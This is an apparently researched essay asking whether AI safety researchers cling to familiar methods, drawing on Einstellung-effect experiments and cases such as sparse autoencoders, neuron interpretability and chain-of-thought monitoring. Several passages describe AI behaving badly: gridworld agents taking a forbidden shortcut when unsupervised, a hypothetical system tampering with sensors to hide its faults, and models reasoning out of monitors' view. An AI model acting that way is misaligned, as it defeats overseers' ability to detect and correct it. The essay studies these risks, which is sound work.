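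The experiments on expertise give this some support, since expert bridge players still beat novices after a deep rule change. But experience helped most where the old knowledge fitted the new problem, and nobody can check how well knowledge of language models would fit AI systems that haven't been built.

### Is there a familiar method, and a better one?

An Einstellung effect requires a familiar method that works well enough to stop people looking for another. In AI safety, that method is to train a language model to imitate human text, then train it further on examples and judgements of good behaviour. The resulting model usually follows ordinary instructions. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes accepts that language models arguably obey common-sense instructions, but attributes this to imitation. A brain-like system would learn mainly by pursuing a reward, a score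 that its programmers define, and would tend to exploit any difference between the score and what they wanted. This is one reason Byrnes concludes in *Foom & Doom 2* that alignment is much harder than most researchers who focus on language models believe.

If Byrnes is right, brain-like AGI would be a one-solution problem, where the familiar method fails. If the commenters who expect extended language models are right, the future looks more like a two-solution problem, where current methods keep working but another might work better.

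Both comparisons are incomplete, because nobody has the optimal solution. Byrnes proposes designing a reward that would give the system good motives, but describes this as an unsolved problem. A safety researcher who sticks with current methods might have nothing better to switch to, but could still overlook that problem and so never start on it.

### Would failure show in time?

In chess, players usually found the better move once the familiar one had clearly stopped working. Safety researchers would benefit in the same way only if their methods failed visibly and early enough. Byrnes and the critics disagree most about whether that will happen.

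Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI abilities won't make large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most and perhaps almost at once, with no more than about 30 person-years of further research. Before that transition, hardly anyone would have a reason to test safety methods on it.

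The commenter who gave the 65% estimate replied that a weak version of any new method should come first, probably combined with language models and running on very large computers. They saw only about a 3% chance that a small team with modest computing power would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. That is an extreme version of what Byrnes fears, so the low estimate doesn't rule out changes that take months and still outpace safety research.

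Even slow progress helps only if the tests work. In the case Carol worries about, a system interferes with the sensors meant to reveal its faults, so researchers see the same reassuring results they would see if their method had succeeded. The problem would have only one solution but seem to have two, because the familiar method would appear to work. No jar or chess experiment has tested this situation.

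### Which changes would be deep?

In the bridge experiment, experts' play worsened most when the experimenters changed a rule their plans relied on. Each safety method also relies on some feature of the system, so the same change to the system can be deep for one method and superficial for another.

| Safety method | What it relies on | What would be a deep change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the system's written reasoning | The system does its important reasoning in words | Reasoning that never leaves the network |
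| Interpretability (studying the network's inner workings) | The network stays the same long enough to study | A system that keeps learning as it runs |
| Training on judgements of the system's actions | Overseers, with help from AI, can tell good actions from bad | Abilities that overseers can no longer judge |
| Limiting access and monitoring actions | The system acts through channels that people control | A system that can get around the controls |

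The second row comes from Byrnes's reply to people who hope interpretability will make brain-like AGI safe. Such a system might have millions of learned ideas to examine, and these would keep changing. Its developers could pause it for each new analysis, but a less careful competitor would not pause its own.

Whether future AI will "be a language model" therefore matters less for safety methods than it first appears. Lasting memory could be a modest addition to a language model, and a researcher might see it as superficial, but it would undermine any method that relied on the system staying the same after training. *my research agenda and work* similarly argues that developers will probably align these extended models with much the same techniques as today, but that the added abilities will change the results. By contrast, the first method in the table might still work on a completely new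 design that reasoned in words.

AI safety researchers seem more likely to mistake a deep change in AI systems for a surface one than to have never heard of brain-like AGI. A changed system would have a familiar name and interface, and most of the old tests would still run on it.

### A field that changes within one kind of model

In Dane's theory, a changing environment keeps experts flexible, but a stream of new language models may not be the right kind of change.

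*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) describes how researchers commit to one type of model. They say they work on "deep learning", for example, and try to make progress by improving it. After a few great successes, such as deep learning's results on the image-recognition contest ImageNet, they come to believe that the type will also work elsewhere. As more people commit to it, the field puts more resources into it. A researcher could see dozens of new models without having to question what they have in common.

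AI safety researchers may also fall short of Dane's other condition, attention to matters outside one's field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that experiments in AI are quick, competition is fierce, and outsiders can't get full access to the best models. Some researchers feel their work is less relevant without that access. Those pressures would keep people's attention on the newest language models, whatever they believed about the long run.

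However, few safety researchers have worked on language models for long, and Dane's entrenchment takes years of practice. The transformer dates from 2017 and the first popular chatbots from 2022. The short-term effect needs far less practice, as a single jar problem was enough to make most students miss a shortcut. So it is reasonable to expect researchers to think of language-model methods first, but less reasonable to assume that they couldn't change their minds.

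If flexibility depends on the variety of systems a person has worked on, newer researchers could be more set in their ways than experienced ones, which is the opposite of what Kuhn would predict. A researcher who started in 2010 has already worked on other kinds of AI, while one who started in 2023 may know only language models.

The critics also work from ideas familiar to them. Byrnes studies the brain and expects brain-like AGI. Wentworth wants to recruit physicists, and one reviewer remarked that most of the post reads like a complaint that the average researcher doesn't share the writer's preference for physics-style approaches. Another brain modeller's *my research agenda and work* predicts that language models will gain the abilities that brain modellers study. These critics' backgrounds may let them see something that others miss, or may have given them a favourite answer. The experiments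 show that both happen, so each argument has to be judged on its merits.

### No direct test

Nobody appears to have tested AI safety researchers for an Einstellung effect. Applying the results from water-jar problems, chess and other professions to these researchers is an inference, and the arguments above rely mostly on observation and imagined examples.

The closest experimental work is on programmers. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023) notes that earlier attempts to overcome the effect mostly used abstract tasks such as water jars and anagrams. It looks for the effect in programming style, where a bad habit can persist because the program still runs. A safety method that still gives acceptable results could persist for the same reason, but writing tidy code is very different from deciding which kind of AI to prepare for.

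*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) claims more generally that experts often fail to produce ideas outside their expertise because their knowledge steers their attention towards familiar solutions too early. It cites Wiley's experiments with baseball fans to support this, so it adds no new evidence about researchers.

A direct test would compare safety researchers who specialise in language models with equally skilled machine-learning researchers who don't. Experimenters could describe an unfamiliar AI system to both groups and ask how they would check that it was safe. The description would have to include a flaw that the usual language-model tests would miss and a simpler test would catch. If the specialists missed the simpler test more often, and found it once they learned that the usual ones had failed, that would be an Einstellung effect of the kind seen in chess. If both groups missed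 it equally often, the more likely explanation would be that the problem was hard.

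## What AI safety researchers did when the systems changed

AI has changed several times since safety researchers began experimenting on it. Each change was a rough test of whether they would keep a familiar method too long. Three cases have enough of a public record to examine. The relevant facts in each are whether the familiar method was working tolerably, whether a better one existed at the time, who found it, and how long that took.

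### From small simulated worlds to language models

In 2017 many safety experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. That year Jan Leike and seven colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of tests for such agents. Each test takes place on a small grid. In one, the agent can walk the long way to its goal or take a shortcut over a forbidden square. A supervisor punishes the shortcut but is present only half the time. A safe agent would always take the long way, but the standard agents that Leike's group tried learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away.

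The researchers kept the worlds simple so that few other things could explain a failure. They saw them as minimal safety checks, since an agent that misbehaves on a grid is unlikely to behave well in a more complicated environment. The tests did this job well enough, but within a few years the systems that most needed checking were language models, which don't act by moving around a grid.

Jan Leike joined OpenAI in 2021, worked on getting language models to follow instructions, and later went to Anthropic. Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt and Shane Legg stayed at DeepMind and helped write its 2025 safety plan, which assumes that developers will keep using current AI methods.

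One important method came from the same period. In June 2017, a group led by Paul Christiano of OpenAI, which included Leike and Legg, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, so people watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, about 900 times. A second network learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a score *r*. It put the chance that a person would prefer the first clip at

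exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

A clip that scores one point more than another should therefore be preferred 73% of the time. The robot then learned with these scores as its reward. The formula doesn't depend on what people are comparing, and by September 2019, researchers at OpenAI were using a version of the method on text, with people picking the best of four samples. The method later became a standard part of training chatbots.

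The grids were less useful for language models, because stepping on a forbidden square has no obvious counterpart in a conversation. The problem behind that test applied more readily, since a language model might also behave well only while somebody is watching. Companies now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, so researchers again have to worry about systems that exploit their reward.

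This history counts against a simple version of the prediction. People with years of practice on small agents switched to a different kind of system, and some of them led the change. But this was an easy test, because nobody at an AI company could have missed the arrival of language models, and the companies wanted help with them. The bridge players who knew that a rule had changed were in a similar position. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the people who studied reinforcement-learning agents in 2017 switched, left the field or carried on, and those who left are harder to trace. People who expect brain-like AGI, which would learn mainly from rewards, could also argue that the field moved away from the more important problem.

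### Why interpretability researchers set neurons aside

The second case is a better test because the change was harder to see. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons, each of which computes one number from the layer before it. Interpretability researchers started with the obvious way to understand a network, which is to work out what makes each neuron active, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In a well-known image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

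The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features (roughly, concepts) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons. A small example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that two neurons store three features, with these patterns:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
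| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature's strength, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the number in that feature's row, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero. If only B is present, this gives 1 for B and 0 for the others, which is correct. If A and B are both present, each reads as 0.5, and if all three are present, they cancel out and all read as 0. The scheme works only if features rarely occur together. A researcher who looked only at the first neuron would see it respond to all three features and find no common theme.

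Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried to undo this mixing with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a sum of patterns,

activity ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each *f* is the strength of that feature, which can't be negative. Training makes two things small at once: the squared error of the reconstruction, and the sum of the strengths. The second part pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a tiny language model with 512 neurons. One neuron had responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their main analysis used 4,096 features, most of which seemed to have a clear meaning.

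One simpler option they had considered first was to build networks in which superposition couldn't occur, but the neurons still came out mixed. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and has to predict the next word in four equally common kinds of text, each with its own next word. If the neuron turns on for the first kind only, the network can predict the right word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its prediction among three words. Its average error, measured by cross-entropy, is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns on for the first two kinds, the network always has to split its prediction between two words, and the error is ln 2, or 0.69. Training favors the mixed neuron because it gives the lower error. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three more ways in which neurons can look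 mixed without superposition.

Researchers gave up on neurons after some effort and explained why, but nobody had a good way to tell how well the replacement worked. Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple measure of success and found none that satisfied them.

### An older method that did better

By 2025 sparse autoencoders were a large part of interpretability research. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared them with older tools on a practical task, building probes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect something from a network's internal activity, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. The researchers collected 113 such detection tasks and tested whether someone who already had five standard ways of building a probe would get better results by adding probes built on sparse autoencoders.

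With plenty of data, the user would have chosen the new probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The new probes also gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. When the test material differed from the training material, for example because it was in another language, they often did worse than an ordinary statistical classifier.

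At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got a similar result when they tried to detect harmful requests. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's activity, worked almost perfectly, even when requests were disguised in new ways. Probes built on about 20 features from a sparse autoencoder handled familiar material but did distinctly worse on the new disguises. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

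Detecting known concepts looks a lot like a two-solution problem. Sparse autoencoders gave tolerable results, but a simpler method from 2016 gave better ones. Kantamneni and colleagues remark that earlier studies varied in how carefully they made such comparisons, and the team nearly made a careless one itself. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they were "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong rival method.

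The comparison with the jars has a limit, though. A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, whereas a sparse autoencoder might find a concept nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues found theirs useful for spotting accidental patterns in their data, such as a difference in punctuation between harmful and harmless requests. Researchers who wanted a tool for discovery were therefore not overlooking probes when they chose something else.

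The researchers who exposed the problem were insiders with a lot to lose. The DeepMind team had released a large public collection of sparse autoencoders, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who worked on both studies, had designed one of the types that Kantamneni and colleagues tested. One team member had already questioned the theory behind the method in a personal essay, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). If years of work on a tool kept people from seeing its flaws, these researchers should have been the least likely to find this one.

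### Back to the neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) next challenged the belief that neurons are too tangled to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they asked how many units a model needs for a piece of grammar, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They kept a small set of units working, held the rest at their average activity and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. The fewer units it needed, the easier the mechanism should be to understand.

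Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders, and Arora and colleagues traced this to two choices of method. Researchers had taken their measurements after the layer had blended its neurons' activity. Measuring the neurons before this step cut the number of units needed to reproduce the model's behaviour by a factor of about 100. Researchers had also used a noisy technique to estimate how much each unit mattered. With a better technique as well, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, matching the sparse autoencoders.

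In October 2026, Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its original evidence. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped write the 2020 paper that made the case for superposition. The only example in that paper was a car feature that seemed to be spread across neurons for dogs, as if hidden there. According to Cammarata, no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons, so nothing was hidden. Cammarata knows of no other published example.

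Cammarata also retrained the old image network with ordinary improvements to its design. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to at least 99%. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in a modern language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as a single job.

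In related work that Anthropic published in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as at what makes it active. One neuron made the word "John" more likely in response to both a question about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and a question about the Bible whose answer was the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like a meaningless mixture if one considers only what makes it active. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

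Not everyone accepts that the problem has gone away. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues silenced the weakest 92% of neuron activity in one model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai applied the same limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it needed rose about twentyfold. Bigger models are therefore still getting harder to understand if a person has to read every important neuron.

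### Overlooked, or reasonably set aside?

Researchers had tried neurons first and rejected them, and in 2023 the evidence for rejecting them looked strong. Cammarata recalls that Bricken and colleagues' raters gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for clarity, and that an OpenAI project the same year could make sense of only 1.7% of neurons. Neurons were still a known option, because some researchers kept working on them. Tigges and colleagues list a string of these studies from 2021 onwards.

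The closest parallel is the pawn push that chess specialists dismissed because it had failed before, although the position had since changed. The conditions for studying neurons had also changed in some ways. Newer network designs are easier to interpret, and AI agents can now examine thousands of neurons and write descriptions of them. But researchers could have removed other obstacles years earlier by moving the point of measurement or asking for a second example of the hidden car. They seem to have been right to set neurons aside in 2023 and somewhat slow to look at them again.

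The word "slow" implies that neurons are the better method, which depends on the task. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained tools. But the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Researchers had been using such classifiers since before sparse autoencoders became popular, and they were still the best option for that task in 2026.

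Both insiders and newer people contributed to the return. Cammarata had been involved from the start, while Jasmine Shone did the Anthropic work in a fellowship programme that brings people into safety research. Their involvement counts against the idea that only newcomers, or only the strongest experts, can change a field.

### Reading what models write

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and safety researchers call this text the chain of thought. Developers commonly have another AI model check it for signs of planned misbehaviour. This method works tolerably well, so people might keep using it after it has stopped working.

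In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended chain-of-thought monitoring but also described how it might fail, calling it "fragile" in the subtitle. They asked developers to consider how their development decisions would affect it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the paper's many co-authors.

Early results were encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were poor at controlling their written reasoning when asked. Such a model would presumably also have trouble keeping a plan out of that reasoning.

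In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought OpenAI's newest model did less of its reasoning in visible text. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes indirectly, by measuring how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text could do more without visible reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, though they stress that both measures are imperfect.

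The British government's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release tests of models. It had warned in May 2026 that oversight would probably become harder. In December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

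From the beginning, AI safety researchers looked for signs that their methods fell short, and they published what they found, including bad news about their own products. The Einstellung effect predicts that people with a working method will not look for such signs. Some researchers also began to change direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now gives more attention to near-term uses, such as inspecting a model's internal activity for misbehaviour that never appears in words, partly because of concern that models' written reasoning would reveal less.

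Recognizing the problem has not solved it, because better text prediction is one of the main ways to make a model more capable. A developer who knows that it weakens monitoring still has a strong reason to pursue it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that every leading company should publish how text prediction and monitorability are related in its models, as OpenAI has done. If companies still rely on written reasoning for monitoring in 2027, the cause could be competition and the lack of a full replacement, though an outsider might take it for a mental habit.

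Researchers could also keep a hidden assumption when they change methods, as many students who watched the card trick did. Those who stop reading a model's text and start reading its internal activity still assume that a dangerous plan takes a form they would recognise. That may well be true, but if it weren't, both methods would fail.

### What alignment researchers think of their own methods

People who are stuck on a familiar solution usually think it is good enough, so satisfaction with current methods would be one sign that safety researchers are stuck. In 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers. They generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives. The company promotes neglected approaches to alignment and relied on volunteers, so its sample may lean towards people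 who share its doubts.

In the 2025 survey of AI experts, which covered a different question, safety researchers leaned slightly towards the view that existing methods can produce AGI. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can expect future systems to resemble today's and still think that nobody knows how to make them safe.

Most of these researchers are dissatisfied and don't believe they have an answer that works, so they are less likely to stop searching early like the chess players who settled for the longer mate. But the effect can also lead people to keep trying variations of a method that has visibly failed, as some did with the jars, so the survey can't show that researchers are considering the right approaches. A better question for a future survey would be which approaches people have considered and rejected, and when they last checked whether their reasons still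 held.

### The delays that nobody can measure

The published dates give a rough idea of how long each change took.

| Change | Familiar approach published | Alternative or warning published | Delay | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences, from robots to text | June 2017 | September 2019 | 27 months | researchers at OpenAI, which had helped to invent it |
| From sparse autoencoders to simple probes | October 2023 | February 2025 | 16 months | a team that included builders of sparse autoencoders |
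| From sparse autoencoders back to neurons | October 2023 | January 2026 | 27 months | Arora and colleagues, then one of the field's founders and others |
| Warning about reliance on written reasoning | July 2025 | July 2025 | none | the people who recommended it |

These delays are short by the standards of science, but their length depends on where one starts counting. Doubts about neurons go back at least to the 2020 paper, and counting from then would make the third delay nearly six years. Four dates from one young field are also far too few for a meaningful average.

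Hindsight also affects the choice of cases. In 2023, moving the point of measurement was one of many things a researcher could have tried, and most of the others would presumably have led nowhere. It looks like an obvious step now that Arora and colleagues have shown that it matters. The return to neurons is so recent that it could turn out to be a mistake, in which case the same events would be an example of researchers who were right to abandon neurons.

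The most serious limit is that the record contains only the alternatives somebody found. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a field is missing many better methods, and that researchers find each one at a random time, after ten years on average. After three years, they will have found about 26% of them. Those will have taken 1.4 years on average, because the slower ones haven't been found yet. A historian looking back then would conclude that the field corrects itself in well under two years, and couldn't know about the other 74%.

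## What helps people find the alternative

Dane argues that experts can avoid much of the loss of flexibility by working in changing surroundings or by paying attention to matters outside their field. Testing that would take years, but psychologists have tried many quicker ways to help people see past a familiar solution, and Luchins was among the first to do so.

### "Don't be blind"

Luchins warned some participants, "Don't be blind", and more than half of them then found the short method, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect*, a short popular account of his 1942 monograph. Without a warning, fewer than one in five used it on the first problems that could be solved either way. The warning seems to have helped a good deal, though up to half of those who heard it may still have missed a sum as simple as 15 + 3. How much it helped is uncertain, because the Einstellung effect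 varied so much between groups that a warned class and an unwarned one might have differed anyway.

An experimenter who warns people "Don't be blind" also more or less tells them that a shortcut exists. In the earlier example with invented timings, looking for a shortcut saved time only if the chance of finding one was above 75%, and the warning could raise anyone's estimate above that. Researchers rarely get such a hint, because nobody knows which of their problems have a better solution.

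General instructions also seem to do little when the better method is hard to see. The chess experimenters asked players for the shortest win, and most masters still missed it. A specific instruction worked much better with radiologists, though writing it required knowing what else might be in the scan. They rarely missed the breast mass when researchers had asked them to look for more than lung cancer.

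Learning about the effect may help too. *Einstellung: Knowledge of the Phenomenon Facilitates Problem Solving* reports a small experiment in which eight people in each of three conditions practised one method and then met an easy problem on which it failed. According to the subtitle, knowing about the effect helped, but with groups of eight, even a rise from two solvers to six could be chance. Luchins and Edith Luchins were pessimistic by 1950, writing that the measures they had tried against the effect had mostly been "quite ineffective" (reprinted by Psychology Software Tools).

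### Real jars at a sink

Participants in the usual version of the jar experiment don't pour any water. In *Einstellung defused*, Vallee-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn (2011) ran two experiments that compared people who solved the problems on paper with people who had real jars and a sink. The second group had no pen or paper and had to produce each amount by filling and pouring. They learned the long method during practice, but stuck to it significantly less on the test problems than the paper group did. In *Diagrams, Jars, and Matchsticks*, Vallée-Tourangeau and Vallée-Tourangeau (2014) add that the group with real jars was more likely to solve the one-solution problem.

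Their explanation is that people given a jar problem on paper fall back on habits from school arithmetic and follow a schema. People at the sink choose their next move by what they see and feel as they handle the jars, so they can notice an easier way to pour. Spatial skill predicted how often people stuck to the long method at the sink but not on paper, which fits the idea that the two groups solved the problems differently.

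A simpler explanation, based on the economical account, is that pouring takes longer than subtracting, so people at the sink may have looked harder for a shortcut because they had more time to save. Suppose the long method takes 75 seconds at the sink and the short one 25. A shortcut then saves 50 seconds, so a six-second search is worthwhile whenever the chance of finding one is above 12%. The estimate of that chance after five practice problems was 14%. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by making the long method just as slow on paper, perhaps with a compulsory wait after each step.

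Luchins and Luchins had already tried supplying real jars and fluid in 1950, but Shulman reports that this did little to weaken the effect. Luchins and Luchins thought people had brought their attitudes to arithmetic into the experiment. Perhaps the later version worked because it took away pen and paper, which left no easy way to do sums. If so, an equivalent for AI safety researchers would be a small working example of an unfamiliar system to study without their usual tools.

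### Six weeks of meditation

Mindfulness means paying attention to the present moment without judging it. Its teachers encourage a "beginner's mind", which sounds like the opposite of a mental set. In *Mind the Trap*, Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012) tested whether mindfulness helps people solve the water-jar problems. They asked everyone for the simplest and shortest solution, then gave a penalty point for each test problem on which a participant used the long method and for each one-solution problem that took over a minute.

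| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness group | 12 people with at least three years' practice | 27 people who had taken a six-week course |
| Comparison group | 15 people about to go on their first retreat | 26 people on the waiting list |
| Highest possible rigidity score | 5 | 6 |
| Average score, mindfulness group | 1.17 | 2.19 |
| Average score, comparison group | 2.93 | 3.42 |

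The first experiment can't show that meditation was the cause, since flexible people may be more likely to keep it up. The second is better evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned 76 people, most of them undergraduates, to the course or the waiting list. The course had seven two-hour sessions and a half-day retreat, plus at least 20 minutes of daily practice at home. The groups differed by 0.58 standard deviations, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

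About 30% of each group was missing from the main analysis, though the gap remained significant when the researchers put twelve of these people back. The waiting-list group took no course, so the group discussions or the expectation of improving could explain the benefit as well as the meditation could. Before the course, the researchers had compared the groups on a word maze with the same structure as the jar problems. But scores on the two tasks correlated at only 0.10, so the maze was a very poor predictor of rigidity on the jars. If rigidity carries over so weakly between two puzzles that researchers designed to be alike, a course that reduces it on one puzzle may not reduce it at work.

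Hughes, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Brief Mindfulness Practice on Sustained Attention, Attentional Inhibition*, gave 117 students either a single short mindfulness session or another activity. The mindfulness group became better at staying focused and ignoring distractions, but no better at rebus puzzles, in which an arrangement of words or pictures stands for a phrase. This doesn't contradict the six-week study, because these students had only one session and had not practised a misleading method first. But better control of attention evidently doesn't always lead to better solutions.

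### Putting the problem aside

Psychologists call time away from an unsolved problem "incubation". *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* describes an analysis by Sio and Ormerod that combined 117 studies and found an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations. If half the people who worked straight through solved a problem, a benefit of that size would mean that about 61% of those who took a break would solve it. Breaks helped more when people did something undemanding than when they did something hard or nothing at all. However, *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* mentions studies that found the opposite.

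One puzzle in this research gives the solver four chains of three links each and 15 cents to join them into a closed necklace. Opening a link costs 2 cents and closing one costs 3. Most people open the end link of every chain, which costs 20 cents. The solution is to take one chain apart completely and use its three links to join the other three chains. *Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* describes an experiment by Silveira, who interrupted people 13 minutes after they got stuck and gave some of them a four-hour break. People who take a break from this puzzle are more likely to solve it later.

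Researchers don't agree on why breaks work. People may keep working on the problem unconsciously, but *Creativity*, a review of the subject, points out that they may just relax, or forget the idea that was misleading them. If forgetting is the reason, breaks should help experts less. A few hours might be enough to forget a wrong approach to a necklace puzzle, but probably not to forget the smothered mate, which the chess players had known for years.

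Another difficulty is that Silveira's participants took their break when they knew they were stuck. Someone who has just solved a two-solution problem by the long method has no reason to put it aside, and neither does a researcher whose usual method gives acceptable results.

None of this tests Dane's claim directly, because the jar and mindfulness experiments used students or members of the public, and water-jar problems have no experts comparable to chess grandmasters. Puzzles such as the necklace also need little special knowledge. Of these remedies, only the broader instruction to radiologists has good evidence from experts doing their own job, and it changed what they were looking for without adding to their knowledge.

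### Newcomers with the same ideas

People in AI safety have advised newcomers to form ideas before reading the literature, so that other people's solutions don't come to mind first. They have also recruited from other disciplines, hoping that outsiders will see what insiders miss, as some did on the website where companies posted unsolved scientific problems.

Some people had argued that funders should support nearly everyone who wants to try AI alignment research, as venture capitalists back many companies and expect a few to succeed. Wentworth (2022) responds in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* that this works best when the bets are independent, and he thinks they are not. He guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some form of training an AI to help align AI. People who know less of the standard arguments tend to suggest training on human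 feedback, or fixing problems as they appear. Those with a background in theory often reinvent systems that work out what people want by watching what they do, which is how Wentworth himself began.

If this is right, people who haven't read the literature still have in mind a familiar solution from their previous field. An engineer who usually trains networks, for example, proposes training another network. The baseball fans who thought of *home* before *glass* had the same problem. Their familiar answer came from baseball, so reading less about word puzzles would not have helped them.

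Newcomers are still a useful source of new ideas despite the repetition, though a less efficient one. At Wentworth's rate of 75%, a group of 11 has a 96% chance of including at least one person who starts with something else. Good ideas would be much rarer. If one in twenty of the unusual suggestions were worth pursuing, a group would need about 240 newcomers for a 95% chance of getting one.

Several readers doubted that the common ideas were bad. One called them reasonable directions, though each was a whole research topic and not yet a plan. Another thought the alignment community was too quick to dismiss ideas that might be useful. Google DeepMind expects AI to eventually do most of the thinking in AI safety, and its 2025 safety plan relies on something close to the suggestion Wentworth heard most often. That suggestion looked like a beginner's mistake in 2022, but it may have been a sensible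 first thought, or the field may now be making the same mistake.

Wentworth estimated that newcomers take about five years to start doing plausibly useful work, and thought they could get there faster by looking for flaws in their own plans. He trained about a dozen people this way in the MATS programme in 2022. They argued over one another's ideas, then spent two days learning to predict Wentworth's objections and one day learning to predict those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Wentworth's "very tentative and subjective" impression was that this saved the typical participant about three years.

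That evaluation had no comparison group, and Wentworth was both the trainer and the judge. People who have spent two days learning to predict someone's objections will probably produce ideas that person finds more mature, whether or not the ideas are better. In response to a similar worry, Wentworth said that participants kept his views separate from their own and could disagree with him while correctly predicting what he would say.

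Another commenter pointed out that the standard objection to an idea may be wrong. A newcomer who learned the objection from a respected mentor may never question it, but might find it easier to challenge in a paper. The chess specialists made this kind of mistake when they rejected the pawn push because they knew why it usually failed.

Experienced people from other fields might avoid some of these traps. Wentworth noticed that philosophers tended to progress unusually fast, and estimated that his own five years on related problems had saved him three or four. One commenter on his post, who said they were a senior person from another discipline, suggested pairing such people with experts and reserving places for them at small workshops. A reader of a post by Akash warned from experience that people with a successful career elsewhere may believe alignment would advance much faster if only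 everyone understood their old field. A trial would provide stronger evidence than these impressions and comments. A programme with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, then have judges who don't know who took part assess the research of everyone in the lottery two years later.

### Asking an AI model

An AI model is likely to find the same solutions familiar as people do, because it learned from what they wrote. This may limit its value as an outsider, even though it has read about far more fields than any person and has no career to protect. Fifty answers from the same model are also less independent than answers from fifty researchers working separately.

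In an early test, *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Contestants sort 16 clues into four groups, and some clues are chosen because they seem to fit the wrong group. Contestants had solved 285 of 494 puzzles, while GPT-4 solved seven at best. When the researchers mixed groups from different puzzles, which kept the clues but removed many of the planned traps, GPT-4 solved up to 68. The traps therefore explain some of its failures, but it still failed on 426 puzzles after many of them were removed, so most of its failures must have had another cause.

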